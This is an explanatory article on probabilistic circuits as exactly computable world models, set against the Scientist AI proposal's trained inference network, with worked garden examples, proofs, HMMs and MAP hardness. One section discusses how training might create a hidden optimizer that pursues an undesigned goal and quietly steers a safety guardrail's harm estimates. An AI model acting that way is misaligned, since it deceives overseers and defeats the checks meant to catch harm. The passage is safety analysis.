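# Probabilistic circuits as world models with exact single-pass inference

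## World models, exact inference and the worry about hidden search

Probabilistic circuits are statistical models, built entirely from sums and products, that compute exact probabilities in a single pass. Most models expressive enough to describe a complicated world can't guarantee this. Engineers usually approximate the probabilities in those models, and one common way is to train a neural network to produce the approximations. Some AI safety researchers worry about what that training might create inside the network. A circuit would make the approximating network unnecessary, but it would limit what the model can represent.

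### What a world model has to compute

A world model assigns probabilities to states of the world. Take a garden with three yes-or-no variables: whether it rained overnight, whether the sprinkler ran, and whether the grass is wet. The garden has eight possible states, and this table is a complete world model of it (the numbers are invented):

| Rain | Sprinkler | Grass | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
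| yes | on | wet | 0.05 |
| yes | on | dry | 0 |
| yes | off | wet | 0.135 |
| yes | off | dry | 0.015 |
| no | on | wet | 0.16 |
| no | on | dry | 0.04 |
| no | off | wet | 0 |
| no | off | dry | 0.6 |

A query is a question put to the model. "How probable is wet grass?" asks for a marginal: the probability of values for some variables, with all the others summed out. Four rows have wet grass, and they add up to 0.345. "How probable is rain, given that the grass is wet?" asks for a conditional, also called a posterior: the probability of some variables given observed values of others. A conditional is a ratio of two marginals:

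$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet}) = \frac{P(\text{rain}, \text{wet})}{P(\text{wet})} = \frac{0.185}{0.345} \approx 0.54$$

Before anyone checks the grass, the probability of rain is 0.2, so wet grass is fairly strong evidence of rain. If the gardener then remembers leaving the sprinkler on, the probability drops to 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. All of these answers come from the same eight numbers.

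The trouble starts with larger worlds. With $n$ binary variables there are $2^n$ states, and a query that fixes $k$ of the variables to observed values $e$ needs a sum over every setting $z$ of the rest:

$$P(e) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}^{n-k}} P(e, z)$$

In the wet-grass example, that sum has four terms. With a hundred unobserved binary variables, it has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ terms, and a computer adding a billion terms a second would need roughly 40 trillion years to finish.

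The main obstacle is computation rather than storage, because modellers rarely write out the whole table. They write local rules instead (how often it rains, how often the sprinkler runs, how likely wet grass is under each combination) and multiply the probabilities. If each variable depends directly on only a few others, the description stays short as variables are added, but the number of terms in the naive sum still doubles with each one.

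Better algorithms help in many cases, but exact inference is #P-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can do this counting in polynomial time (steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size), according to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

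### The Scientist AI design

One proposal for safer AI faces the problem of computing this sum. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would only estimate probabilities, as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. Scientists could use it in research. It could also act as a guardrail, blocking another AI's action whenever the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

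The design separates a world model from an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories that might explain a body of observations $D$, and weights each theory $T$ by how well it fits and how short it is:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T) \cdot 2^{-\text{length of } T \text{ in bits}}$$

Each extra bit of description halves a theory's weight, so a longer theory has to earn its length by fitting the data better. The inference machine takes a question $X$ and a candidate answer $Y$, and outputs the probability of $Y$ given $X$, averaged over the theories:

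$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

The sum over theories has far too many terms to enumerate, and each term contains a second sum. In Bengio and colleagues' wet grass example, a theory may state directly how probable wet grass is when it rains. But inferring the probability of rain from wet grass requires weighing snow, sleet and every other possible cause, along with anything the question leaves out, such as whether someone turned on a sprinkler.

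Bengio and colleagues regard exact inference as intractable, so they train a neural network to do inference instead. The world model generates synthetic training samples, each a fragment of a causal theory with values for its variables, and real data can optionally supplement them. This approach is called amortized inference because most of the computation happens once, during training, and later queries need little. The main older alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws samples by a random walk through possible states. Bengio and colleagues consider it often slow and inaccurate, in part because the walk has trouble moving between separate clusters of likely states.

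They justify the split by arguing that describing a world is usually much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, while optimal play is computationally infeasible and even strong play requires a comparatively large network. Similarly, the equations of physics are short, but there are molecules whose properties nobody can calculate exactly from them.

Bengio and colleagues point to objectives for this kind of training whose only optimum is the exact conditional probability, so more computation should bring the network closer to it, with no limit set by the amount of real data. They acknowledge that a real network will not reach the optimum.

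Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, recast the design around a single Predictor, $Q$. Given a statement $y$ and a context $x$, it outputs $Q(y \mid x)$, an estimate of the posterior $P_n(y \mid x)$. $P_n$ is the result of conditioning a broad prior on a fixed dataset of $n$ observations, each marked as either an established fact or something somebody wrote or said. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, gives an example in which the input is a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05.

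The Predictor works with an Explainer, a trained component that generates further statements that might bear on the query. If the query is whether a conjecture holds, the Explainer might generate a sketch of a proof. The Predictor evaluates these statements, and the system can average its answer over several sets of them. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a computational-efficiency device. It picks a few promising terms from a sum that is too long to compute in full.

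The recasting also changes what counts as the world model. In the 2025 design, the world model was a component separate from the inference machine, and it generated theories and training data. In the 2026 version, the exact answers are those of $P_n$, an ideal that nobody can compute in general, and the trained network approximates $P_n$.

### Inference error and model error

An answer from such a system can be wrong in two ways. Inference error is the gap between the answer returned ($Q$) and the exact answer implied by the model's distribution ($P_n$). Model error is the gap between $P_n$ and the true distribution ($P^*$). The notation is from Bengio and colleagues.

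In the garden example, the table implies a probability of 0.54 for rain given wet grass. If a network trained to imitate the table returns 0.60, its inference error is 0.06. Now suppose the table is also out of date, and the sprinkler runs three days in four instead of the one in four that the table implies. The true answer is then about 0.29, so the table's answer is off by 0.25 even when the inference is exact.

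The errors can also cancel. A network that returned 0.40 would match the table less accurately but be closer to the truth. So checking predictions against real outcomes is not enough to measure a system's inference error.

More computation can reduce inference error, so the 2025 paper uses the term "computational uncertainty" for cases that more computing would resolve without new data. Reducing model error requires better data or a better choice of model. The safety result in the 2026 paper is relative to $P_n$ and does not establish whether $P_n$ itself accounts for the relevant hazards.

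The inference error to worry about most in a guardrail is a confident one, such as the network returning a 0.1% chance of harm when the probability under $P_n$ is 30%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such errors become vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming $Q$ converges to $P_n$ on the queries it receives in use. Their guarantee is only asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how quickly this happens with a practical amount of compute.

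### How training could reward hidden search

The worry about hidden search starts from inference error. In plain steps:

1. A neural network of fixed depth performs a limited number of computational steps in each pass, however hard the query is.
2. For many queries, every known way of computing the exact answer takes far more steps than that. Some inference error is therefore likely to remain however long training lasts.
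3. Training adjusts the network's weights in whatever direction reduces the error. It scores the output, and places no restriction on the internal procedure that produced it.
4. Search is one procedure that could reduce the error. A few explanations of the evidence often carry most of the probability in the sum, so a network that generated candidate explanations, compared them and relied on the best would get close to the full answer.
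5. Training could thus produce a search that no designer wrote, with a standard for "best" that no designer chose.

The general argument predates Scientist AI. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would favour a model that runs an optimization process, which they called a mesa-optimizer. Tic-tac-toe gives no reason to expect one, since a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. But the best chess programs of the time relied on hand-written tree search, and Hubinger and colleagues thought a network trained to play chess well without it would plausibly have to learn something similar internally.

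They offered a toy model of the difference. Suppose a task comes in $N$ varieties, each needing its own policy, and training has $P$ bits of "optimization power" to spend (one bit halves the space of options). Building a learned procedure that can do $x$ bits of its own optimization on each case costs $f(x)$. Training spreads the remainder over all $N$ varieties, so the total applied to any one case is

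$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As $N$ grows, the first term approaches zero but $x$ does not, so diverse tasks favour optimization inside the learned model. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions, and they were mainly considering reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. Applying the argument to inference networks is an extrapolation, though a natural one, because $N$ is enormous for a network that must handle arbitrary questions about the world.

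However, the same paper hypothesizes that a penalty on computing time should disfavour learned search, because it pushes the work back into training, which can prepare useful shortcuts in advance. Fixed depth is a hard limit on computing time, so the limit that makes exact answers unattainable also restricts how much search could fit inside the network. It is not obvious which effect is larger. Letting a network store intermediate results and continue over many steps would loosen the limit.

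Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that a system might learn a criterion that agrees with the designers' objective on the training cases but differs from it elsewhere. In their example, designers train a system to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The system may learn to head for red things, and nobody will notice until the doors are blue. Searching for likely explanations is not dangerous in itself, but a guardrail would fail in a similar way if it learned a procedure that ranks explanations well on the training queries and systematically understates harm on new ones.

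Such a procedure is quite different from a system with aims of its own. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but conceded that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. They also expected it to be hard to tell whether a given network contains an optimizer, partly because the term lacks a precise definition.

The Scientist AI researchers aim to avoid implicit agency, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as goal-seeking that no one asked for and that may not be visible in a system's stated answers. One of Bengio and colleagues' remaining concerns is that an optimizer in the Predictor's weights could produce generally coherent explanations while steering the outputs that matter for safety. They expect the coordinated errors this would require to be very rare. In the 2025 paper,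 they also argue that limited computation makes the network less likely to use any on hidden plans.

### Choosing a model with cheap exact answers

A different response is to omit the inference network and build the world model only from probabilistic circuits. The hardness result applies to world models in general, but some restricted classes escape it, including these circuits. One pass over a circuit's sums and products gives an exact marginal in time proportional to the circuit's size, and a conditional is the ratio of two such marginals.

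For queries of this kind, the inference error is zero apart from rounding, so no one has to train a network to reduce it. Designers would still fit the circuit to data to reduce model error. The tradeoff is that some distributions would need a circuit too large to be practical, and where the real world resembles one of these, the limit on circuit size adds model error.

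## How a probabilistic circuit answers a question in one pass

A probabilistic circuit uses weighted sums and products to combine simple distributions, each over one or a few variables, into a distribution over all the variables. If the sums and products meet two structural conditions, the arithmetic that gives the probability of a complete state also gives any marginal.

### Leaves, sums and products

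The circuit is a directed acyclic graph: its nodes are joined by one-way edges that never form a loop. A leaf holds a simple distribution, usually over a single variable. A product node multiplies the outputs of its children, the nodes that feed into it. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children's outputs, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The top node, called the root, outputs the probability of the whole state. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) writes $p_n(x)$ for the output of node $n$ when the state is $x$. At a leaf, this is just the probability that the leaf's own distribution gives to $x$. The other two types of node compute

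$$\text{Product node:}\quad p_n(x) = \prod_{c} p_c(x)$$

$$\text{Sum node:}\quad p_n(x) = \sum_{c} \theta_{n,c}\, p_c(x)$$

Here $c$ runs over the node's children, and $\theta_{n,c}$ is the weight on the edge from child $c$.

Here is a small circuit for the garden variables, with new numbers. The root is a sum node with two children, and each child is a product of three leaves:

| Component | Weight | Rain | Wet grass | Sprinkler on |
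| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

To find the probability of rain, wet grass and no sprinkler, each leaf outputs the probability of its own variable's value, the product nodes multiply, and the root mixes the results:

$$0.3 \times (0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9) + 0.7 \times (0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.5) \approx 0.201$$

The two structural conditions concern a node's scope, the set of variables its distribution covers. A leaf's scope is its own variable or variables, and any other node's scope is the union of its children's scopes. A circuit is smooth if every sum node mixes children with the same scope. It is decomposable if every product node multiplies children that share no variables. The garden circuit is smooth because the root's two children each cover all three variables, and it is decomposable because the three leaves under each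 product node each cover a different variable.

### Why setting leaves to 1 gives a marginal

In any smooth and decomposable circuit, setting every leaf for a variable to 1 and running the usual pass sums out that variable and gives the exact marginal. The proof works upward from the leaves. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) gives the same argument for continuous variables, with integrals in place of sums.

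Let $y$ be the observed values and $z$ the variables to sum out. We claim that every node outputs the correct marginal over its own scope.

1. Take a leaf over one variable. If the query fixes the variable, the leaf outputs the probability of the fixed value. If the query sums the variable out, the correct output is the total of all the leaf's probabilities, which is 1.

2. Take a sum node whose children already output correct marginals. Additions can happen in any order, so the sum over $z$ moves inside the mixture:
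$$\sum_z \sum_c \theta_c\, p_c(y, z) = \sum_c \theta_c \sum_z p_c(y, z)$$
The marginal of a mixture is therefore the same mixture of the children's marginals. Smoothness matters here because it means that the sum over $z$ covers the same variables for every child.

3. Take a product node with two children. Decomposability means that each summed-out variable belongs to only one of them, so $z$ splits into separate parts $z_1$ and $z_2$, and $y$ splits in the same way. The first child's output doesn't depend on $z_2$, and the second child's doesn't depend on $z_1$, so the sum factors:
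$$\sum_{z_1} \sum_{z_2} p_1(y_1, z_1)\, p_2(y_2, z_2) = \left(\sum_{z_1} p_1(y_1, z_1)\right)\left(\sum_{z_2} p_2(y_2, z_2)\right)$$
The same step works for any number of children.

4. Every node's children come before it in the pass, so correctness carries all the way up to the root.

The pass uses each edge once, so the amount of computation is proportional to the number of edges. In a circuit with a million edges, summing out a hundred variables takes about as much work as summing out one.

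The proof assumes that the leaves are easy to sum or integrate. This is trivial for a yes-or-no variable, and common continuous distributions work too. Leaves with these distributions can also handle ranges. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Probabilistic Circuits*, give the example of a leaf with a normal distribution (mean 1, standard deviation 0.1). If the query restricts the variable to values below 1.1, the leaf outputs about 0.84, and the rest of the pass is unchanged.

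It is easy to see what goes wrong without decomposability. Suppose a product node multiplies two leaves that are both about rain. The first gives rain 0.9 and no rain 0.1, and the second gives rain 0.2 and no rain 0.8. The node's output is 0.18 for rain and 0.08 for no rain, so summing out rain should give 0.26. But setting both leaves to 1 gives 1. The reason is that the pass has in effect computed

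$$(0.9 + 0.1)(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.08$$

and the two middle terms combine rain in one leaf with no rain in the other, which is not a possible state. If this node were the whole circuit, dividing by a constant would repair it. In a larger circuit, the size of the error can differ from one product node to the next, so a sum node above them would mix them in the wrong proportions.

Without smoothness, the pass gives too small a total. Suppose a sum node gives equal weight to a leaf about rain and a leaf about wet grass. Over the four joint states, each leaf's probabilities appear twice, once for each value of the variable it ignores, so the correct total is 2, but the pass gives 1. This problem is easier to fix. For discrete variables, multiplying each child by a node for the variables it lacks makes the circuit smooth, with only a polynomial increase in size. Peharz calls smoothness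 "a bit of a cosmetic property" and treats decomposability as the key property.

Conversely, Choi and colleagues also prove that if a circuit's structure gives correct marginals in this way for every choice of weights and leaf distributions, the circuit must be smooth and decomposable. Some circuits that violate these conditions still give correct answers, but only because of their specific weights and leaf distributions.

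### The probability of rain given wet grass

In the garden circuit, the conditional probability of rain given wet grass takes two passes. One computes the probability of wet grass, with rain and the sprinkler summed out. The other computes the probability of rain and wet grass together, with only the sprinkler summed out. These are the outputs at each node:

| Node | Pass for wet grass | Pass for rain and wet grass |
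| --- | --- | --- |
| Component 1: rain leaf | 1 | 0.9 |
| Component 1: grass leaf | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Component 1: sprinkler leaf | 1 | 1 |
| Component 1: product | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Component 2: rain leaf | 1 | 0.1 |
| Component 2: grass leaf | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Component 2: sprinkler leaf | 1 | 1 |
| Component 2: product | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Root | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The answer is the ratio of the two root values:

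$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet}) = \frac{0.23}{0.38} \approx 0.605$$

Before the observation, the probability of rain is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$, so observing wet grass makes rain much more likely. Rain and wet grass are independent within each product node, and the dependence between them comes from the root, which combines the two components. Both are common in component 1 and rare in component 2, so seeing one is evidence for the other. If they were independent overall, the probability of both would be $0.34 \times 0.38$, or about 0.13, rather than 0.23.

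In the circuit, wet grass lowers the probability that the sprinkler ran from 0.38 to about 0.25. In the table of eight states from the previous section, wet grass raises it from 0.25 to about 0.61, as expected. The circuit's arithmetic is exact, but its two components cannot represent sprinklers wetting the grass. Wet grass makes the rainy component more likely, and the sprinkler seldom runs in that component. The error comes entirely from the model, not from inference, and a better circuit would fix it.

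### All single-variable marginals from one backward pass

A second pass, from the root back down to the leaves, gives the posteriors of all the variables together, so a circuit with a thousand variables doesn't need a separate pass for each one. Darwiche worked out the method in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2000; journal version 2003).

Each leaf is written as a function of indicators, inputs that switch values on and off. The rain leaf in component 1 becomes $0.9\lambda_{\text{rain}} + 0.1\lambda_{\text{no rain}}$. Setting the first indicator to 1 and the second to 0 records an observation of rain, while setting both to 1 sums out the rain variable. If the indicators are left as symbols, the garden circuit is a polynomial with one term for each of the eight states, and every term contains exactly one of the two rain indicators.

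Differentiating with respect to $\lambda_{\text{rain}}$ therefore keeps the terms where it rained and drops the others. With the other indicators set to match the evidence, the derivative equals the probability of rain together with that evidence:

$$\frac{\partial P(\text{wet})}{\partial \lambda_{\text{rain}}} = P(\text{rain}, \text{wet})$$

The backward pass computes all such derivatives by the chain rule, as backpropagation does in a neural network. The root's derivative is 1. Below a sum node, each child gets the node's derivative times the edge weight. Below a product node, each child gets the node's derivative times the outputs of the other children. A node with several parents adds up their contributions.

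For wet grass, the upward pass has already given outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 at the two product nodes. The backward pass then gives the rain leaf a derivative of $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ in component 1 and $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$ in component 2. The sprinkler leaves get the same two numbers. So

$$P(\text{rain}, \text{wet}) = 0.24 \times 0.9 + 0.14 \times 0.1 = 0.23$$

$$P(\text{sprinkler}, \text{wet}) = 0.24 \times 0.1 + 0.14 \times 0.5 = 0.094$$

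Dividing each by 0.38 gives 0.605 for rain and 0.25 for the sprinkler. The derivative for the "dry grass" indicator is 0.62, the probability that the evidence would have had if the grass had been dry. Darwiche points out that questions about changing or withdrawing an observation need no extra pass.

The upward and backward passes each use every edge once, so their total running time is still linear in circuit size. Together they give the posterior of each variable individually, but not the joint posterior of every pair. The pairwise posteriors come from second derivatives, and computing all of them multiplies the running time by roughly the number of variables.

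The backward pass also limits how far rounding can distort an answer. Darwiche gives the bound

$$\text{rounding error} \leq \epsilon \sum_{i} |\text{derivative}_i \times \text{output}_i|$$

where the sum runs over all nodes except the leaves, and $\epsilon$ is the relative rounding error at each node. In the garden example the sum is 0.76. With ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the error in the probability of wet grass is on the order of $10^{-16}$.

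### A hidden Markov model as a circuit

Hidden Markov models (HMMs) predate all the work on circuits and are a good example of a circuit that handles a large problem. An HMM describes a sequence of observations, such as the words of a sentence. At each step the model is in one of $N$ hidden states. The state determines the probabilities of the current observation and of the next state.

To find the probability of a sequence directly, one would add up the probabilities of every possible path through the hidden states. There are $N^T$ paths for a sequence of length $T$. The forward algorithm avoids this by keeping one number per state. Let $\alpha_t(i)$ be the probability of the first $t$ observations $z_1, \dots, z_t$ together with being in state $i$ at step $t$. Then

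$$\alpha_1(i) = \pi_i\, b_i(z_1)$$

$$\alpha_t(i) = \left(\sum_j a_{ji}\, \alpha_{t-1}(j)\right) b_i(z_t)$$

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \sum_i \alpha_T(i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of starting in state $i$, $a_{ji}$ is the probability of moving from state $j$ to state $i$, and $b_i(z_t)$ is the probability of the observation $z_t$ in state $i$. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) explains the algorithm as the distributive law plus caching. Many paths share the same beginning, so the algorithm adds up the beginnings once and reuses the result.

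These equations describe a circuit. Each $b_i(z_t)$ is a leaf. Each sum over $j$ is a sum node with the transition probabilities as weights, and multiplying by $b_i(z_t)$ is a product node. The last line is the root. The circuit is decomposable because the sum in the second equation covers observations 1 to $t-1$, while the leaf covers only observation $t$. It is smooth because $\alpha_{t-1}(j)$ covers the same observations for every $j$.

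Unlike in the definition above, the weights going into a sum node here need not add up to 1, because the probabilities $a_{ji}$ add up to 1 over the *next* state $i$. Running the recursion from the end of the sequence to the beginning gives a circuit with normalized weights and the same distribution. Peharz notes that any smooth and decomposable circuit with unnormalized weights has a normalized version with the same structure.

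With 100 hidden states and 50 observations, there are $10^{100}$ paths, but the circuit has only about half a million edges, mostly the $100 \times 100$ transitions between each pair of neighbouring steps.

If an observation is missing, its leaves are set to 1. An HMM over sentences can therefore give the exact probability of a word in the middle of a sentence given the words on both sides. A standard large language model predicts each word from the words before it, and conditioning on later words is much harder. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) describes the ability to compute arbitrary marginals and conditionals as a defining advantage of circuits over such models.

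The values of $\alpha_t$ shrink at every step, and in a long sequence they eventually become too small for a computer to store. The usual remedy, described in *Distributed Arithmetic Coding for Sources with Hidden Markov Correlation* (2021), is to divide the values by their total at each step. The product of those totals is the probability of the sequence.

A single pass uses every edge once, but the number of layers is not fixed. The HMM's circuit has roughly two layers per observation, so a sequence of 50 observations needs about 100 layers, and each step of the forward algorithm depends on the one before it. Unlike the fixed-depth network in the argument about hidden search, a circuit has as many nodes and layers as exact inference requires, and for some distributions that number is enormous.

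### Two origins and a common name

Probabilistic circuits have two origins. One is Darwiche's work on Bayesian networks, which are models written as local rules like the garden's. Darwiche's method compiles such a network into a circuit once, in advance, and answering a query then takes only additions and multiplications. Darwiche hoped this would let Bayesian networks run on cheap dedicated hardware, including in consumer electronics.

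The table of eight garden states shows how this works. It comes from three local rules: it rains with probability 0.2, the sprinkler runs with probability 0.25 whatever the weather, and the chance of wet grass depends on both. Writing $r$, $s$ and $w$ for the indicators of rain, sprinkler on and wet grass, and $\bar{r}$, $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{w}$ for their opposites, the factored polynomial is

$$0.2\,r\,\big[0.25\,s\,w + 0.75\,\bar{s}\,(0.9\,w + 0.1\,\bar{w})\big] + 0.8\,\bar{r}\,\big[0.25\,s\,(0.8\,w + 0.2\,\bar{w}) + 0.75\,\bar{s}\,\bar{w}\big]$$

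This circuit is smooth and decomposable. Setting $\bar{w}$ to 0 and every other input to 1 gives 0.345, the same probability of wet grass as adding up four rows of the table. The circuit also handles the sprinkler correctly, because it has separate grass leaves for each combination of rain and sprinkler. Factoring saves little with only three variables, but the savings can be huge in larger networks, depending on how the variables are connected.

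Poon and Domingos (2011), in *Sum-Product Networks*, observed that inference in an ordinary model amounts to reorganizing an enormous sum of products into a manageable one, and that this often fails. They proposed sum-product networks, which are in the manageable form from the start and are learned from data rather than derived from a Bayesian network. Training adjusted the weights of a large circuit to fit the data, and they reported that the resulting networks filled in missing parts of images better than the deep networks of the time.

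In *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016) describe arithmetic circuits limited to sums and products as equivalent to sum-product networks, apart from slight differences in syntax. They also note that researchers had learned arithmetic circuits from data, with a penalty on the number of edges, before sum-product networks appeared.

Poon and Domingos relaxed some of the older requirements. They replaced decomposability with a weaker condition called consistency, which lets two children of a product node share a variable as long as they never require opposite values of it. This added little because, according to Peharz, any smooth and consistent circuit has a decomposable equivalent that is larger by at most a factor linear in the number of variables. A more important difference is that compiled arithmetic circuits are normally deterministic,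 meaning at most one child of each sum node is non-zero for any complete state. The compiled garden circuit is deterministic, but the two-component mixture is not. Determinism is needed to find the most probable state, but not to compute marginals.

Several other research groups had developed their own versions, such as cutset networks and probabilistic sentential decision diagrams. Choi and colleagues grouped them under the name probabilistic circuits in an October 2020 manuscript, which classifies them by structural properties and shows which queries each property makes tractable. Choi had already used the name in the talk *Probabilistic Circuits* (2019), which was based on tutorials by a larger group. The manuscript was never finished, but it remains a standard reference for the definitions.

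### Sum nodes as hidden variables

A sum node has a natural interpretation as a hidden variable that the circuit has already summed out. In the two-component garden circuit, imagine a variable $Z$ for the type of weather, with component 1 as rainy weather and component 2 as dry weather. The root's weights are then the prior probabilities of the two types, and each product node is the distribution of the garden given one type:

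$$P(r, w, s) = \sum_{k=1}^{2} P(Z = k)\, P(r, w, s \mid Z = k)$$

The circuit works without anyone observing $Z$, and its components don't have to correspond to anything a person would recognize.

Conditioning on evidence also updates the hidden variable. Observing wet grass raises the probability of the rainy component from 0.3 to $0.24 / 0.38$, or about 0.63. Peharz shows that updating the weights this way at every sum node, and conditioning the leaves, gives a new circuit with the same structure that represents the whole conditional distribution. With the new weights, the probability of rain is $0.63 \times 0.9 + 0.37 \times 0.1$, again about 0.6.

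In a deeper circuit, each sum node has its own hidden variable, and a choice at one node determines which others matter. A complete set of choices selects one simple product of leaves. The circuit is therefore equivalent to a single mixture of all such products, which can be exponentially many. In the HMM with 100 states and 50 steps, there is one product for each of the $10^{100}$ hidden paths. The pass includes every path in its total without listing them individually. By contrast, the Explainer in the Scientist AI design selects only a few explanations.

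The original justification for this interpretation had a gap. Poon and Domingos made the hidden variables explicit by adding indicators for them below each sum node. Peharz and colleagues showed that this can make a higher sum node non-smooth. Suppose the higher node has two children, and only one leads to the lower sum node. The lower node's hidden variable is then in the scope of only that child. The model also doesn't specify how that variable is distributed when the other child is chosen.

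Their repair adds a "twin" sum node on the branch that bypasses the original. The twin's children are the hidden variable's indicators, with any weights that add up to 1, such as equal weights. The twin outputs 1 whenever the hidden variable is summed out, so the distribution over the visible variables does not change.

Hidden variables make it simple to sample from a circuit. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes sampling as a walk from the root down to the leaves. At a sum node, the walk picks one child at random in proportion to the weights. At a product node, it follows every child. At a leaf, it draws a value from the leaf's distribution. In the garden circuit, the walk chooses rainy weather with probability 0.3 or dry weather with probability 0.7, then draws rain, wet grass and the sprinkler separately from the chosen component. Hidden variables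 also allow training by expectation-maximization, a standard method for models with unobserved variables. It alternates between estimating how probable each hidden choice is for each data point and adjusting the weights to match those estimates.

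## Questions that stay hard even for a circuit

A smooth and decomposable circuit computes any marginal in one pass, but some other queries on the same circuit have no known algorithm that is fast in every case. Tractability therefore depends on both the class of models and the type of query. Each type of query below needs its own structural property, and most become intractable without it.

### The most probable state

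A MAP query asks for the single most probable assignment, rather than for a probability. The obvious method is to run the usual pass with every sum replaced by a maximum. Here is a small mixture on which it fails:

| Component | Weight | Rain | Wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Each of the four states gets some probability from both components:

| State | From component 1 | From component 2 | Total |
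| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, wind | 0.216 | 0.144 | 0.36 |
| Rain, no wind | 0.324 | 0.016 | 0.34 |
| No rain, wind | 0.024 | 0.216 | 0.24 |
| No rain, no wind | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.06 |

The pass with maxima finds the largest single contribution, 0.324, and returns rain without wind. The most probable state is actually rain with wind, which ranks second in each component but has the highest total probability. The pass maximizes over the state and the component together, but answering the query requires summing out the component, which is a hidden variable, before maximizing over the state.

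Determinism fixes this. In a deterministic circuit, at most one child of each sum node is non-zero for any complete state, so each row of the second table would have at most one non-zero contribution. Adding the contributions is then the same as taking the largest, and the two maxima can trade places:

$$\max_x \sum_c \theta_c\, p_c(x) = \max_x \max_c \theta_c\, p_c(x) = \max_c \theta_c \max_x p_c(x)$$

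At a decomposable product node, the children share no variables, so the pass can maximize each one separately. Tracing the branches that achieved the maximum back down from the root gives the maximizing state.

The compiled garden circuit from the previous section is deterministic. When the grass is wet, the circuit's rain branch gives 0.05 with the sprinkler on and 0.135 with it off, and its no-rain branch gives 0.16 with the sprinkler on and 0 with it off. The root takes the maximum, 0.16, so the most probable explanation of the wet grass is that the sprinkler ran and it didn't rain.

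Choi and colleagues also prove that, conversely, the circuit must be deterministic if the pass with maxima is correct for every choice of weights. Other algorithms might still work on non-deterministic circuits, but the hardness results make a good general one unlikely. *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (2017) proves that MAP is NP-hard even for circuits of height two, the same shape as the weather mixture. *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* (2017) shows that it is also NP-hard to guarantee an answer within a factor of $2^{s^\delta}$ of the best, where $s$ is the size of the circuit and $\delta$ is any fixed number below 1. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a size of 10,000, that factor is $2^{100}$.

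These are worst cases, and many circuits are easier. Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, avoid determinism, which they call highly restrictive, by using operations that remain tractable without it. Their basic algorithm samples states from the model, computes each one's exact probability and keeps the most probable. It can stop with a certain answer once that state is more probable than all the unseen states combined. In the weather mixture, drawing the two rainy states is enough, because the more probable one has probability 0.36 and the unseen states total only 0.30.

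Otherwise, the algorithm stops after

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\hat{p}} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

draws, where $\hat{p}$ is the best probability so far, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated shortfall and $\delta$ is now the tolerated chance of failure. With $\hat{p} = 0.001$, a 5% shortfall and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 4,400 draws. But with hundreds of variables, even the most probable state may have a minuscule probability, and the number of draws is then hopeless.

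The most probable state may not be what anyone needs. Peharz gives the example of a continuous variable that falls near −10 with probability 0.999 and extremely close to 9 with probability 0.001. The density is highest at 9 because that small probability sits in a very narrow spike. The mean, −9.981, would be a better guess for someone who wants to be close to the truth, and a circuit can compute means without determinism.

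### The best values for some variables

A marginal MAP query asks for the best values of some variables $q$, given evidence $e$, with the remaining variables $z$ summed out:

$$\max_q \sum_z p(q, z, e)$$

The marginal MAP answer can contradict the MAP answer. In the garden example, the most probable complete explanation of wet grass has no rain. But if we sum out the sprinkler and ask only whether it rained, rain is more probable than no rain, 0.185 to 0.16.

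With only a few query variables, one can compute a marginal for every combination of their values and pick the largest, but this becomes impractical when there are many. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) proves that marginal MAP in Bayesian networks is complete for the class NP<sup>PP</sup>, whereas ordinary MAP is only NP-complete. Roughly, a problem in NP<sup>PP</sup> would be easy for a machine that could guess an answer and then check it with a subroutine that compares huge sums in one step. Marginal MAP stays NP-complete even on polytrees, which are networks with no loops when edge directions are ignored, although marginals and ordinary MAP are both easy to compute there.

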